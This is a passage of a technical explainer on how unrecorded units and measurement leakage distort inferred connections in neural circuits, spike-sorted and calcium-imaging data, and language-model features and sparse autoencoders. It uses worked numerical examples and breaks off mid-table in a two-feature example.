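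The main addition is a factor for each hidden neuron on the path, which depends on the neuron's gain, or how much its firing rate changes when its input changes. With the exponential function that Brinkman and colleagues use in their large simulations, the gain equals the firing rate. An effective connection can therefore change when hidden neurons become more or less active, even if no synapse changes. If H in the example had a gain of 0.5 instead of 1, the indirect effect would halve and the effective connection would be +0.14. A researcher who recorded A and B on two days, with H more excitable on one of them, could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the synapse had changed.

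Brinkman and colleagues applied the formula to a circuit with the same layout as A, B and H. Their hidden neuron also inhibits itself, to imitate the pause after each spike. The effective connection is excitatory at first, because the direct signal arrives first, and turns inhibitory when the signal through the hidden neuron arrives. This agrees qualitatively with earlier measurements in a real circuit of this type. A single overall value, such as the −0.22 above, can hide this change of sign.

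Brinkman and colleagues then built a different circuit that gives nearly the same result. Its hidden neuron doesn't inhibit itself but is inhibited by a second hidden neuron, which the first recorded neuron also excites. The linear example has the same ambiguity. If H inhibits itself with weight −0.6, A's net effect on H is 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. If H doesn't inhibit itself, but A also excites a hidden unit K with weight 0.6 and K inhibits H with weight 0.5, the net effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The effective connection from A to B is 0.05 in both networks. Recordings of A and B can't identify the hidden wiring, though Brinkman and colleagues allow that small differences might distinguish some candidate circuits given an impractically large amount of data.

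Their derivation uses the average input from the hidden neurons and ignores its fluctuations. They also assume that the researcher can measure effective connections without error. The results below therefore show only the distortion from paths through hidden neurons. In a real analysis, confounding would add to this distortion.

### How the error depends on the recorded share

Brinkman and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons, with a 20 per cent probability of each possible connection, and treated three of the neurons as recorded. Only four of the six possible connections among the three were real, but every pair had an effective connection in both directions, because some path almost always links any two neurons in a large random network. Each neuron also appeared to influence itself. The effective versions of three real connections were nearly right, with slightly altered timing. The fourth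 real connection was purely excitatory, but its effective version turned inhibitory after a short time.

The seriousness of this problem generally depends on how strong the synapses are. A large network stays stable only if individual weights shrink as the number of neurons grows, and theorists usually compare two rates of shrinking. In a weakly coupled network, weights are inversely proportional to the number of inputs per neuron. In a strongly coupled network, they are inversely proportional to the square root of that number, and excitation and inhibition roughly balance. With about 200 inputs per neuron, a typical weight is 1/200 in the first case and about 1/14 in the second.

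Any two neurons in the simulated network have about 40 paths between them that pass through one other neuron. Each path contributes the product of its two weights, about 1/40,000 with weak coupling and 1/200 with strong coupling. Because the signs are random, the 40 contributions typically add up to only about six times the size of one. This total is tiny compared with a direct connection under weak coupling, but not under strong coupling. With strong coupling, the total stays about as large relative to a direct connection in a larger network, because the number of paths grows fast enough to offset the smaller weights.

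Brinkman and colleagues' approximate formula for a random network gives the following errors when the overall weight strength is 1, close to the largest value at which their network stays stable. Each error is the typical difference between effective and true weights, as a percentage of the typical true weight.

| Share of neurons recorded | Error, strong coupling | Error, weak coupling |
|---|---|---|
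| 90% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 29% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 41% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 44% | 2.6% |

In the strongly coupled simulations, the error reached about 50 per cent at the smallest shares because the formula leaves out the longest paths. The "typical true weight" is an average over all pairs, and four in five pairs have no connection. When the average includes only existing connections, the error is about a fifth of a typical weight. A researcher could still identify most strong connections but would have difficulty telling weak ones from absent ones.

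The main term in the formula is proportional to the square root of the hidden share, so the error in the strong-coupling column changes little when few neurons are recorded. Recording 10 per cent of the neurons instead of 1 per cent takes ten times as many cells and reduces the error only from 44 to 41 per cent. Most of the improvement comes after the researcher has recorded more than half of the network. According to Brinkman and colleagues, experiments on cultured neural tissue fit strong coupling better than weak, so the strong-coupling column, though less favourable, is probably more relevant to brains.

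The calculation assumes that the researcher records neurons at random, but an electrode picks up whatever lies near it. In *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022) simulated cascades of activity spreading over a grid. Recording random units roughly preserved the distribution of cascade sizes, while recording a square patch added peaks that the full system didn't have. They also describe snowball sampling, which starts from one unit and follows its connections outwards, for example with a tracer injected into a neuron. This seems well suited to finding hidden mediators, since a search that starts from A first reaches the units that A drives.

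In *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons from simulated spiking activity*, Zaytsev, Morrison and Deger (2015) tried to classify every possible connection among 1,000 simulated neurons as excitatory, inhibitory or absent, using only the neurons' spikes. With all 1,000 neurons recorded, they misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of the connections. When they hid random subsets of the neurons and repeated the analysis on the rest, the error rate rose with the share hidden, mainly because the estimated weights of unconnected pairs, which should all be near zero, spread out until they overlapped with the weights of real connections.

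Zaytsev and colleagues report that even the smallest samples gave results substantially better than chance, which they put at 33 per cent errors. That is the error rate of guessing at random while keeping the right proportions of each type. It is a lenient standard, because only 20 per cent of the possible connections existed, so calling every pair unconnected would give just 20 per cent errors.

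### Errors that remain with every neuron recorded

Zaytsev and colleagues got their best result on data from the same type of model they used for the analysis. In a harder test, the simulated neurons and synapses had varying strengths and delays, while the analysis assumed one time constant and one delay for all. The error rate rose to 6 per cent, or 3.6 per cent with a penalty on large weights, even though no neuron was hidden.

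Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that this kind of mismatch causes systematic errors. Even with unlimited data from every cell, sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. Their test network was a ring in which every neuron had the same pattern of weights to its neighbours. According to Medical Xpress (2020), in *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits...*, they kept this architecture fixed and strengthened all the connections from weak to strong. The false connections appeared when the recurrent weights were strong and the network produced its own activity patterns.

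If a recorded neuron C drives both A and B, a method has to "explain away" the correlation between A and B by attributing it to C, or it will infer a false direct connection. It can do this only as well as its model describes C's influence. Suppose the model captures 90 per cent of the variance of C's signal, C drives B with weight 0.5, and A has no effect on B. If C drives A with weight 0.8, the regression assigns A a false weight of 0.09. If C drives A with weight 0.98, so that A and C are almost identical, the false weight is 0.36. The model is equally good in both cases, but in the second A is a much better stand-in for the 10 per cent that the model misses.

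Strong recurrence makes many neurons nearly identical in this way. Modeling a recorded neuron wrongly then has an effect similar to leaving part of that neuron out. Das and Fiete suggest that pushing the circuit far from its usual state with a simple suppressive input, and recording soon afterward, may reduce the problem because the neurons are then less correlated.

The finding also shows a limit to what better recording technology can achieve. Recording every neuron leaves no hidden units, but researchers still need a model that fits the neurons well, and Das and Fiete consider some mismatch inevitable with real data. The false connections in their simulations weren't effective connections, because the neurons didn't influence each other in the direction and strength that the method reported.

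### Moments left out of the analysis

A recorded neuron can also act as a hidden variable if the analysis ignores some moments of its activity. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, the 2026 study of the roundworm *C. elegans*, calls this omitted-lag bias. Its example is a neuron whose activity depends on its own last two values:

```
x(t+1) = a1 × x(t) + a2 × x(t−1) + noise
```

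If the researcher predicts x(t+1) from x(t) alone, the slope is a1 + a2 × b, where b is the slope for predicting x(t−1) from x(t). This is the omitted-variable formula again, with the neuron's own earlier activity, x(t−1), as the confounder. For a1 = 0.5 and a2 = 0.3, b is 0.71 and the estimate of a1 is also 0.71 instead of 0.5.

Predicting x(t+2) from x(t) while leaving out x(t+1) makes x(t+1) a hidden mediator. The slope of this prediction is 0.66, while the direct influence of x(t) on x(t+2) is 0.3. Of the extra 0.36, 0.25 is real influence that passes through x(t+1), and 0.11 is confounding by x(t−1). Including x(t+1) in the analysis recovers the direct influence of 0.3.

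The worm study builds its method around this repair. The researchers trained a denoising model, the type of model behind many image generators, on short windows of neural activity to estimate how strongly each neuron influences every other neuron at a later moment. They used windows of three moments to estimate influence across two time steps, windows of four for three steps, and so on, so that the analysis includes every moment in between.

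The repair does not help at one time step, because there is no moment in between and the window is just a pair, which is what gave 0.71 in the example. The missing moment comes before the window, but the study's proof assumes that the window contains every past moment that affects the last one. At one step this holds only if nothing older than the previous moment matters, yet the researchers developed the method because slower signals do matter in a brain. Adding earlier moments to the window would fix this but make the model larger. The main comparison with the worm's wiring diagram uses the one-step estimates.

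The recordings also contain only four images per second. Signals can cross a synapse in tens of milliseconds, so a chain of several neurons can fire between two images. If A excites B and B excites D within 250 milliseconds, A appears to act directly on D even if the recording includes all three. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate processes this fast.

### Does recording most of a worm solve the problem?

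For neurons that are completely hidden, the study proves that the estimated influences equal the true ones among the recorded neurons, rescaled by the noise, plus a bias term. The bias comes from uncertainty about the hidden neurons that the recorded activity doesn't resolve. It disappears if, for example, the hidden neurons are independent of the recorded ones given the past. The theorem sets no upper limit on the bias, so its size in the worm has to be determined empirically.

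The researchers argue that the problem of unmeasured neurons is "substantially mitigated" because the worm has only 302 neurons and they could reliably identify 189 of them (63 per cent) in the head. They add that the wiring is nearly the same in every worm, so recordings from 21 animals give complementary views of one circuit.

The connectivity analysis covers only the 80 units that appeared in at least 15 worms. Some of these units merge a left and a right neuron, but even if all of them did, they would cover only 160 of the 302 neurons, or 53 per cent.

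Recording a share of that size also removes less of the error than one might expect. If the square-root rule for strongly coupled random networks held in the worm, recording 63 per cent of the neurons would reduce the distortion from hidden paths by 39 per cent, compared with recording almost none. Recording 160 cells would reduce it by 31 per cent, and 80 cells by 14 per cent. These numbers are only a rough guide because the worm's wiring isn't random. The actual reduction could be larger if the hidden neurons have little effect on the recorded ones, or smaller if they include hubs.

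Pooling the worms doesn't help much either, because the 80 units were nearly the same from worm to worm. Averaging over 21 animals makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove the bias from the other neurons. Pooling would reduce that bias if different animals revealed different neurons and the analysis combined them into a more complete network, which is the idea behind deliberately rotating which neurons are recorded.

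The study's results are compatible with a large remaining bias. The study scored the estimated influences by the probability that a randomly chosen connected pair of neurons ranks above a randomly chosen unconnected pair, so guessing gives 0.5. In simulations with 20 neurons, all of them recorded, the method scored 0.83. Against the worm's wiring diagram it scored 0.58, about the same as plain correlation between neurons (0.576). It was better than plain correlation at ranking connections by strength, with a rank correlation of 0.20 against 0.11.

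Hidden neurons can't account for all of the drop from 0.83 to 0.58, because slow imaging, an incomplete wiring diagram and real neurons that don't follow the model would also lower the score. The method agreed somewhat better, at 0.64, with the atlas that Randi and colleagues made by stimulating one neuron at a time. That atlas records effective connections, so we would expect better agreement if the method also picked up influences that travel through other cells. But simple correlation showed a similar, smaller improvement, so this is weak evidence.

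The researchers could test their argument more directly by removing some of the 80 units at random, repeating the analysis and seeing how much the estimated influences among the rest change. If removing 20 units barely changed them, the neurons never included in the analysis would be less of a concern, provided they resemble the removed ones. That is doubtful for the motor neurons along the worm's body, because a recording of the head misses them as a group.

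## Leakage between neighbouring measurements

Recording more units doesn't help if leakage mixes their signals, because two measurements can then correlate even when the units are unrelated.

### The mixing model

Take the network in which A drives B with weight 0.3 and the hidden unit C drives both. Suppose the instrument that measures B also picks up 20 per cent of A's signal:

```
measured A = A
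measured B = B + 0.2 × A
```

Without the leak, the slope for predicting B from A is 0.7. Each unit of A now adds a further 0.2 to measured B, so the slope rises to 0.9:

```
0.9 = 0.3 (A's effect on B) + 0.4 (hidden unit C) + 0.2 (leakage)
```

Only a third of the slope is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Recording C and adding it to the regression would remove the 0.4, but A's weight would then be 0.5, because holding C fixed does not remove a signal that comes from A itself.

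The effect of a leak depends on its direction. If 20 per cent of B leaks into A's measurement instead, the slope drops slightly, from 0.7 to 0.68. The leak raises the covariance from 0.7 to 0.9, but it also raises the variance of measured A from 1 to 1.32.

With many units, each measurement is the unit's own signal plus a fraction of each neighbour's. If the table L holds the fractions, with the leak from unit *j* into measurement *i* in row *i* and column *j*, then

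```
measurements = (I + L) × signals
```

where I is the identity matrix, as before. Leakage often runs both ways. Suppose A and B are completely unrelated, each with variance 1, and each measurement contains 20 per cent of the other unit:

```
measured A = A + 0.2 × B
measured B = B + 0.2 × A

covariance = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4
variance   = 1 + 0.2 squared   = 1.04
slope      = 0.4 / 1.04        = 0.385
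```

The true slope is 0. The false slope is almost twice the leak, because A's and B's signals each appear in both measurements. It is also larger than the real connection of 0.3 in the three-unit network.

An unmeasured unit can still leak into the measurements of other units. If C leaks 0.2 into B's measurement, C's weight on measured B rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the omitted-variable formula gives a slope of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Leakage can create a false slope even when the unmeasured unit influences no other unit. If a hidden unit N leaks 0.2 into the measurements of two unrelated units, it confounds the measurements but not the units. The same formula applies, with leak fractions in place of connection weights, and gives a false slope of 0.2 × (0.2 / 1.04) ≈ 0.04.

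One such neighbour has little effect. Ten independent ones would produce a slope of 0.29. Ten that rise and fall together would produce a slope of 0.8, because their leaks add up to a single signal with weight 2.

### Spikes assigned to the wrong neuron

Spike-sorting software groups the spikes in an electrode's recording into clusters by shape, with each cluster meant to represent one neuron. It makes mistakes when two neurons have similar spikes, when spikes overlap in time or when the shape of a neuron's spikes drifts. The software puts each spike in only one cluster, so these mistakes move a share of one neuron's firing rate to another rather than copying every spike.

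*Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data* (Vincent and Economo, 2024) describes an animal that responds to two cues, with some neurons firing only for the first and others only for the second. A cluster might take 87 per cent of its spikes from a neuron that fires for the first cue and 13 per cent from one that fires for the second. If the cues are equally frequent and the cluster averages 10 spikes per second, it will fire 17.4 spikes per second for the first cue and 2.6 for the second. A researcher would conclude that a single neuron responds to both.

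The usual check relies on the refractory period, the short time after each spike during which a neuron cannot fire again. Vincent and Economo assume 2.5 milliseconds for mice. If a cluster contains two spikes closer together than that, at least one came from another neuron. Researchers count these violations and divide by the number of spikes in the cluster.

Most contaminating spikes cause no violation, so the violation rate is much lower than the contamination, the share of the cluster's spikes that came from other neurons. Suppose a cluster fires 10 spikes per second, 9 from its main neuron and 1 from a neighbour:

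1. Each spike from the main neuron creates a forbidden window from 2.5 milliseconds before it to 2.5 milliseconds after it, 5 milliseconds in all.
2. Nine windows cover 45 milliseconds of each second, or 4.5 per cent of the time.
3. If the neighbour fires independently, 4.5 per cent of its spikes fall inside a window, which makes 0.045 violations per second.
4. Dividing by 10 spikes per second gives a violation rate of 0.45 per cent.

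A contamination of 10 per cent therefore shows up as fewer than one violation per 200 spikes. The general rule, and its solution for the contamination, are

```
violation rate = 2 × refractory period × firing rate
                   × contamination × (1 − contamination)

contamination  = ½ × (1 − √(1 − 2 × violation rate
                                / (refractory period × firing rate)))
```

The equation has a second solution above one half, which researchers ignore because they define the main neuron as the one with the most spikes in the cluster. If many neurons contaminate the cluster, their spikes also violate the refractory period with one another, so the same violation rate implies less contamination. The table applies both versions of the equation to a violation rate of 0.5 per cent.

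| Cluster's firing rate (spikes per second) | Contamination, one other neuron | Contamination, many other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 28% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 29% |

Laboratories commonly accept a cluster if its violation rate is below a fixed threshold between 0.1 and 1 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5 per cent, a laboratory would keep a cluster that fires 4 spikes per second with 45 per cent contamination from another neuron, and discard one that fires 20 spikes per second with 6 per cent contamination.

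### When the contamination estimate fails

The formula is unreliable when a recording contains few violations. A cluster that fires 2 spikes per second with 5 per cent contamination should produce an average of 0.6 violations in ten minutes, so more than half of such recordings would contain none. Even at 20 per cent contamination, about one in seven would contain none. In Vincent and Economo's simulations, an estimate with a typical error of a fifth of its value took hundreds of minutes of recording for clusters firing once or twice per second, and tens of minutes for clusters firing more than 5 times per second. With slow clusters, chance can also produce more violations than the formula allows, which leaves the formula with no solution. Vincent and Economo cap the estimate in such cases, at 50 per cent if they assume a single contaminating neuron.

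Their contamination estimates for individual clusters from simulated ten-minute recordings were typically off by 13 percentage points. The errors went both ways, so the estimated mean across 1,000 clusters was off by only about 2 points. The method can therefore be used to estimate how clean a data set is, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a particular neuron.

The formula also assumes that the two neurons fire independently. If they tend to be active at the same moments, they violate the refractory period more often and the formula overestimates the contamination. If they fire at different moments, it underestimates it. In one set of simulations, three clusters with the same firing rate and violation rate had contaminations ranging from 13 to 36 per cent. In the two-cue experiment, neurons that prefer different cues are seldom active together, so the check is least sensitive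 to the contamination that would make a neuron appear to respond to both. Vincent and Economo derive a version that uses the firing rates over time, but it requires a guess about which neurons contaminated the cluster.

Researchers can also defeat the check by accident. If they delete the spikes that cause violations, the violation rate falls to zero while nearly all the contaminating spikes remain. In the example above, this would remove only 4.5 per cent of the neighbour's spikes. Some sorting software has a similar effect because it ignores any spike that follows another too closely. The formula then needs a correspondingly shorter refractory period.

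Vincent and Economo applied their method to 12 public data sets from mice. The median contamination in each data set ranged from 3.1 to 50 per cent and averaged 12.9 per cent. The average of the means was 24.1 per cent, which suggests that many clusters were clean and a minority were very contaminated. No recording technology or sorting method stood out as better. The estimates come from a formula tested only on simulated spikes, and some laboratories may have discarded bad clusters before publishing. The estimates are therefore more useful as a guide to the general scale of contamination than for ranking the data sets.

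Spike-sorting software that reduces one error can increase another. *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings* compares ordinary clustering with a method designed to stop sorting errors from distorting the measured correlations between neurons. The new method found more spikes in all 293 cells and left little or no distortion in the correlations. It also raised the rate of refractory violations in many cells, so some of the additional spikes probably belonged to other neurons.

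### Light and current that spread

In calcium imaging, neurons contain an indicator that brightens when calcium enters an active cell, and a microscope films these changes. The neuropil, a dense mesh of the fibres through which neurons send and receive signals, lies between the cell bodies. *Review of data processing of functional optical microscopy for neuroscience* describes the neuropil signal as background light from scattering and from out-of-focus parts of neurons. The light that a researcher attributes to one cell therefore includes some of this background as well as the cell's own light.

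Neighbouring cells sit in the same neuropil, whose many fibres fluctuate partly together, so this resembles the case of ten unrecorded neighbours that rise and fall in unison. If the shared light has a quarter of the variance of each cell's own signal, two unrelated cells will have a correlation of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The measured effect is of similar size. In *Visually Driven Neuropil Activity and Information Encoding in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, the average correlation between neurons' fluctuations was about 0.15 to 0.3 before the researchers corrected for neuropil and about 0.05 afterwards, close to the values from careful electrode recordings. The researchers also estimated spike rates from the light to get the corrected figure, so the subtraction may not account for the whole drop.

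Electrodes have a similar problem because electric current spreads through brain tissue. The spread is useful for spikes, since the pattern across several contacts helps the software identify the neuron. But electrodes also record slower voltage changes, which sum the currents of many cells. Neighbouring contacts record overlapping mixtures of these currents, and nobody can sort them into individual neurons. The spread is practically instantaneous, while a signal takes time to cross a synapse. A correlation with no delay between two contacts may therefore come from current spread, although a hidden input that reaches two groups of cells at the same moment would produce the same correlation.

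### Subtracting too much

If a researcher knows the leak fractions and has measured every source, they can undo the mixing exactly by multiplying the measurements by the inverse of I + L. With two units that leak 20 per cent into each other, this means subtracting 0.2 of each measurement from the other and rescaling. If they use the wrong fraction, the error returns, possibly with the opposite sign:

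| Fraction subtracted | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope between two unrelated units | 0.385 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.42 |

Subtracting twice the true leak makes two unrelated neurons appear to inhibit each other about as strongly as they seemed to excite each other before the correction. Subtracting the right fraction still leaves a small error if each measurement has its own noise, because the subtraction copies that noise, with its sign reversed, into the other measurement. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the signals, the corrected slope is −0.08.

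In calcium imaging, researchers measure the neuropil signal and subtract a fraction of it from each cell's signal. *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice*, for example, measures the neuropil in a band 3 to 30 micrometres from the cell's edge, excluding other cells. The fraction to subtract is hard to choose. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* estimates it from blood vessels about the size of neurons. These vessels should emit almost no light of their own at the indicator's wavelength, so any light that seems to come from them must have leaked in from the surroundings.

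Other researchers choose the fraction of the neuropil signal to subtract so that the corrected signal is uncorrelated with the neuropil. This can remove a real relationship between the cell and its surroundings. In the three-unit network with a 20 per cent leak, a researcher who used this method to correct measured B for A would subtract 0.9 times A, removing the true effect along with the leak. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* limits this risk by applying the criterion only to each cell's baseline.

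*Review of data processing of functional optical microscopy for neuroscience* recommends checking for over-correction by looking for large negative dips in the corrected data, since a cell can't give off a negative amount of light. In a study of the whisker area of the mouse brain, *Enrichment drives emergence of functional columns and improves sensory coding*, subtracting 70 per cent of the neuropil signal, as several earlier studies had done, appeared to over-correct most cells and greatly reduced the number that responded to touch. Subtracting too much also lowers correlations, so a drop in correlations after a correction is weak evidence that the correction was right.

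A similar error occurs in electrode recordings. Researchers often subtract each contact's voltage from its neighbour's to cancel what the two share, but this can make the resulting differences correlated even when the original signals are unrelated. For example, if three contacts have unrelated signals of equal variance, contact 1 minus contact 2 and contact 2 minus contact 3 have a correlation of −0.5, because both contain contact 2's signal with opposite signs.

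### Overlapping directions in language models

A computer reads every activation of a language model exactly, so nothing leaks from one neuron's measurement into another's. Leakage occurs when researchers measure features. If a feature is a direction in a layer's activity, its strength is how far the activity extends along that direction. Any other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it will also affect the reading. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

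Suppose the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.2, and on some input the features have strengths 3 and 5. Reading along the first direction gives 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4, and reading along the second gives 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6. This is the mixing model with cosines as the leak fractions, so two unrelated features of variance 1 would again have a slope of 0.385 between their readings. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also write the reading as the feature's own signal plus cross-talk from overlapping features, with a residual for everything the feature model leaves out.

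If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in small networks trained on artificial data. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, each active on only a few inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom interfere.

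Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two features are stored on a single line, one as positive values and the other as negative. A threshold that discards values of the wrong sign reads both features correctly unless they are active together, when they cancel and both appear absent. If each feature is independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the threshold recovers 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear reading, which has no threshold, recovers half. A linear probe, the standard tool for testing whether a model represents something, can therefore score poorly on a feature that the model stores well.

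Geometry alone forces only small overlaps between features. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 dimensions per layer. If a layer held 65,536 features, the most closely aligned pair would need a cosine of at least 0.02, according to a limit that Shi and colleagues report. But small leaks add up. If 100 unrelated features of variance 1 were active at once, each with an overlap of 0.02, their combined leak into another feature's reading would typically be 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, as large as the leak from one neighbour with a cosine of 0.2. The number of features active at once therefore matters more than the number stored. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that under reasonable sparsity a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, and later layers can still read them easily.

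### How much real directions overlap

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps in four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature, represented by the direction the model uses to predict it. The average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to the layer's width, so a typical overlap is about 1 divided by the square root of the width, or 0.03 for a width of 1,000. This is close to the smallest overlap that geometry allows. But tokens are not the kind of feature that interpretability researchers usually look for in a model's middle layers.

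Directions for related concepts overlap much more. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.75, those for "outgoing" and "careless" 0.64, and those for "calm" and "careless" −0.71. A mean cosine can hide overlaps like these because positive and negative values cancel. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a mean of only 0.003 over all 73,920 pairs of 385 personality directions, yet a single component accounts for 36.6 per cent of the variation among them. If the directions are about equally long, the typical cosine, ignoring its sign, must therefore be at least 0.36.

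Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, from the activations of two Llama models on pairs of opposite words. The top three components accounted for more than 45 per cent of the directions' variation in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger, compared with 9 per cent for any three components if the directions were perpendicular. When they pushed a word along one direction inside the model, the model's ratings of the word on the other scales also shifted, in proportion to the cosines between the directions.

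These overlaps differ from stray light in a microscope because the model's own later layers respond to them, whereas light from the neuropil distorts the recording without affecting the cell. The cosines also predicted how strongly the same scales correlated in a survey of 1,750 Americans, so they seem to reflect associations that people share. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a reason for a network to learn such overlaps. If two features usually occur together, a leak from one into the reading of the other is mostly correct, and the network can use it to represent both more efficiently.

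A researcher who still wants separate readings of two features can read each along a direction perpendicular to the other, which removes the leakage between them. With more features than dimensions, no set of reading directions removes all the leakage. Shi and colleagues calculate the error when all features are unrelated and vary equally. With twice as many features as dimensions, reading each feature along its own direction gives an error with at least as much variance as the feature itself. The best linear reading halves that minimum. A threshold gives better readings of sparse features, as in the example of two features on one line. In practice researchers also have to find the directions, often with a sparse autoencoder, which can add more mixing by folding a feature it doesn't track into a correlated one.

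Forcing the directions apart can over-correct here too. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made all its personality directions perpendicular, but pushing the model along them worked much less well, apparently because the traits share structure that the model needs. The paper ended up separating only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) instead penalised overlap while training a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, then adjusted the language model to work with it. The overlaps fell as the penalty rose, and the model solved school mathematics problems about as well as before. A model can therefore work with less overlap, but this method doesn't provide a cleaner reading of the original model, because the adjustment changed it.

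### False connections between features

Overlap affects connections as well as readings. One feature influences another if the direction it writes to overlaps with the direction the other reads from. In a crowded layer, almost every pair overlaps a little, so a map of the connections contains many that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). They trained two copies of a small network, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful connections were strong in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

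In 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured the same effect in a language model with one layer and 256 dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions and learned features. For a sample of these, they measured how much removing a connection changed the model's prediction error. One of the strongest connections from the token "IN" raised the probability of "utions" coming next, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. Whenever that connection had an effect, it made the prediction worse.

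The strength of a connection was a poor guide to its usefulness, since helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength. A connection's effect on the model's output was a better guide, and the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the 70 per cent with the smallest effects raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, which lowered the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about 1 per cent. Removing 85 per cent lowered that probability by about 10 per cent. Even so, more helpful connections remained than there were parameters in the original model.

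## Features missing from a sparse dictionary

To find the feature directions in a layer of a language model, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the layer's activity. The SAE learns a fixed number of directions, almost certainly fewer than the model has features. The features it leaves out are unmeasured units in the analysis, and they can distort the ones it finds.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

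An SAE rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. A latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an input, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the rewritten activity:

```
latents            = threshold(encoder × (activity − decoder bias) + encoder bias)
rewritten activity = decoder × latents + decoder bias
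```

The threshold turns negative values into zero, so most latents are off for any one input. The biases are learned constants, and the SAE adds the decoder bias to every reconstruction. Suppose only two latents respond to the word "Lily", one for female names with strength 3 and one for flowers with strength 1. The reconstruction is then the decoder bias, plus three times the first latent's decoder direction, plus the second latent's decoder direction.

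Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce a loss with two parts:

```
loss = squared error + penalty × total latent activity
```

The squared error is the squared distance between the real activity and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty keeps the number of active latents small. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on that number. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit as an average over many inputs. On average, usually a few dozen latents out of thousands are active.

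Neither part of the loss measures what a latent means. Researchers work out its meaning afterwards by looking at the texts that activate the latent.

### Which features get a latent

The researcher chooses the number of latents, the SAE's width, and training determines which features they represent. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) analyzes a simplified layer in which every feature is either on or off and all feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1. If each latent follows exactly one feature, leaving out a feature increases the average squared error by the probability that the feature is on. The increase is 0.1 for a feature that is on for one input in ten and 0.0001 for one that is on for one input in 10,000. An SAE with too few latents for every feature therefore minimizes its error by omitting the rarest ones,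 which may include the one the researcher wants to study.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested how much a narrow SAE misses. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They compared each latent in a larger SAE with the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one, and counted the latent as novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

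In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask checked the classification by adding latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the smaller SAE's squared error. Of the other 879, 598 increased it, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and its reconstruction then included it twice.

The 657 novel latents are 43 per cent of the larger SAE. The post gives a general figure of about 35 per cent, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as one-third for each doubling of width. These figures depend on the cutoff. Leask and colleagues set it at 0.7 for GPT-2, the point where added latents stopped helping, and the same procedure gave 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Chance differences between training runs explain little of the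 result, since only 6 per cent of latents lacked a match when the two SAEs had the same width.

The latents that did have a match were often narrower versions of latents in the smaller SAE, or combinations of them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as science, fame and Germany. A wider SAE therefore adds missing features and also narrows or combines existing ones.

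### Feature hedging in a two-feature example

A feature without a latent of its own doesn't simply disappear from the dictionary. Suppose a layer represents two features along perpendicular directions of length 1, with these inputs:

| Input | Share of inputs | Activity along features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60% | (0, 0) |
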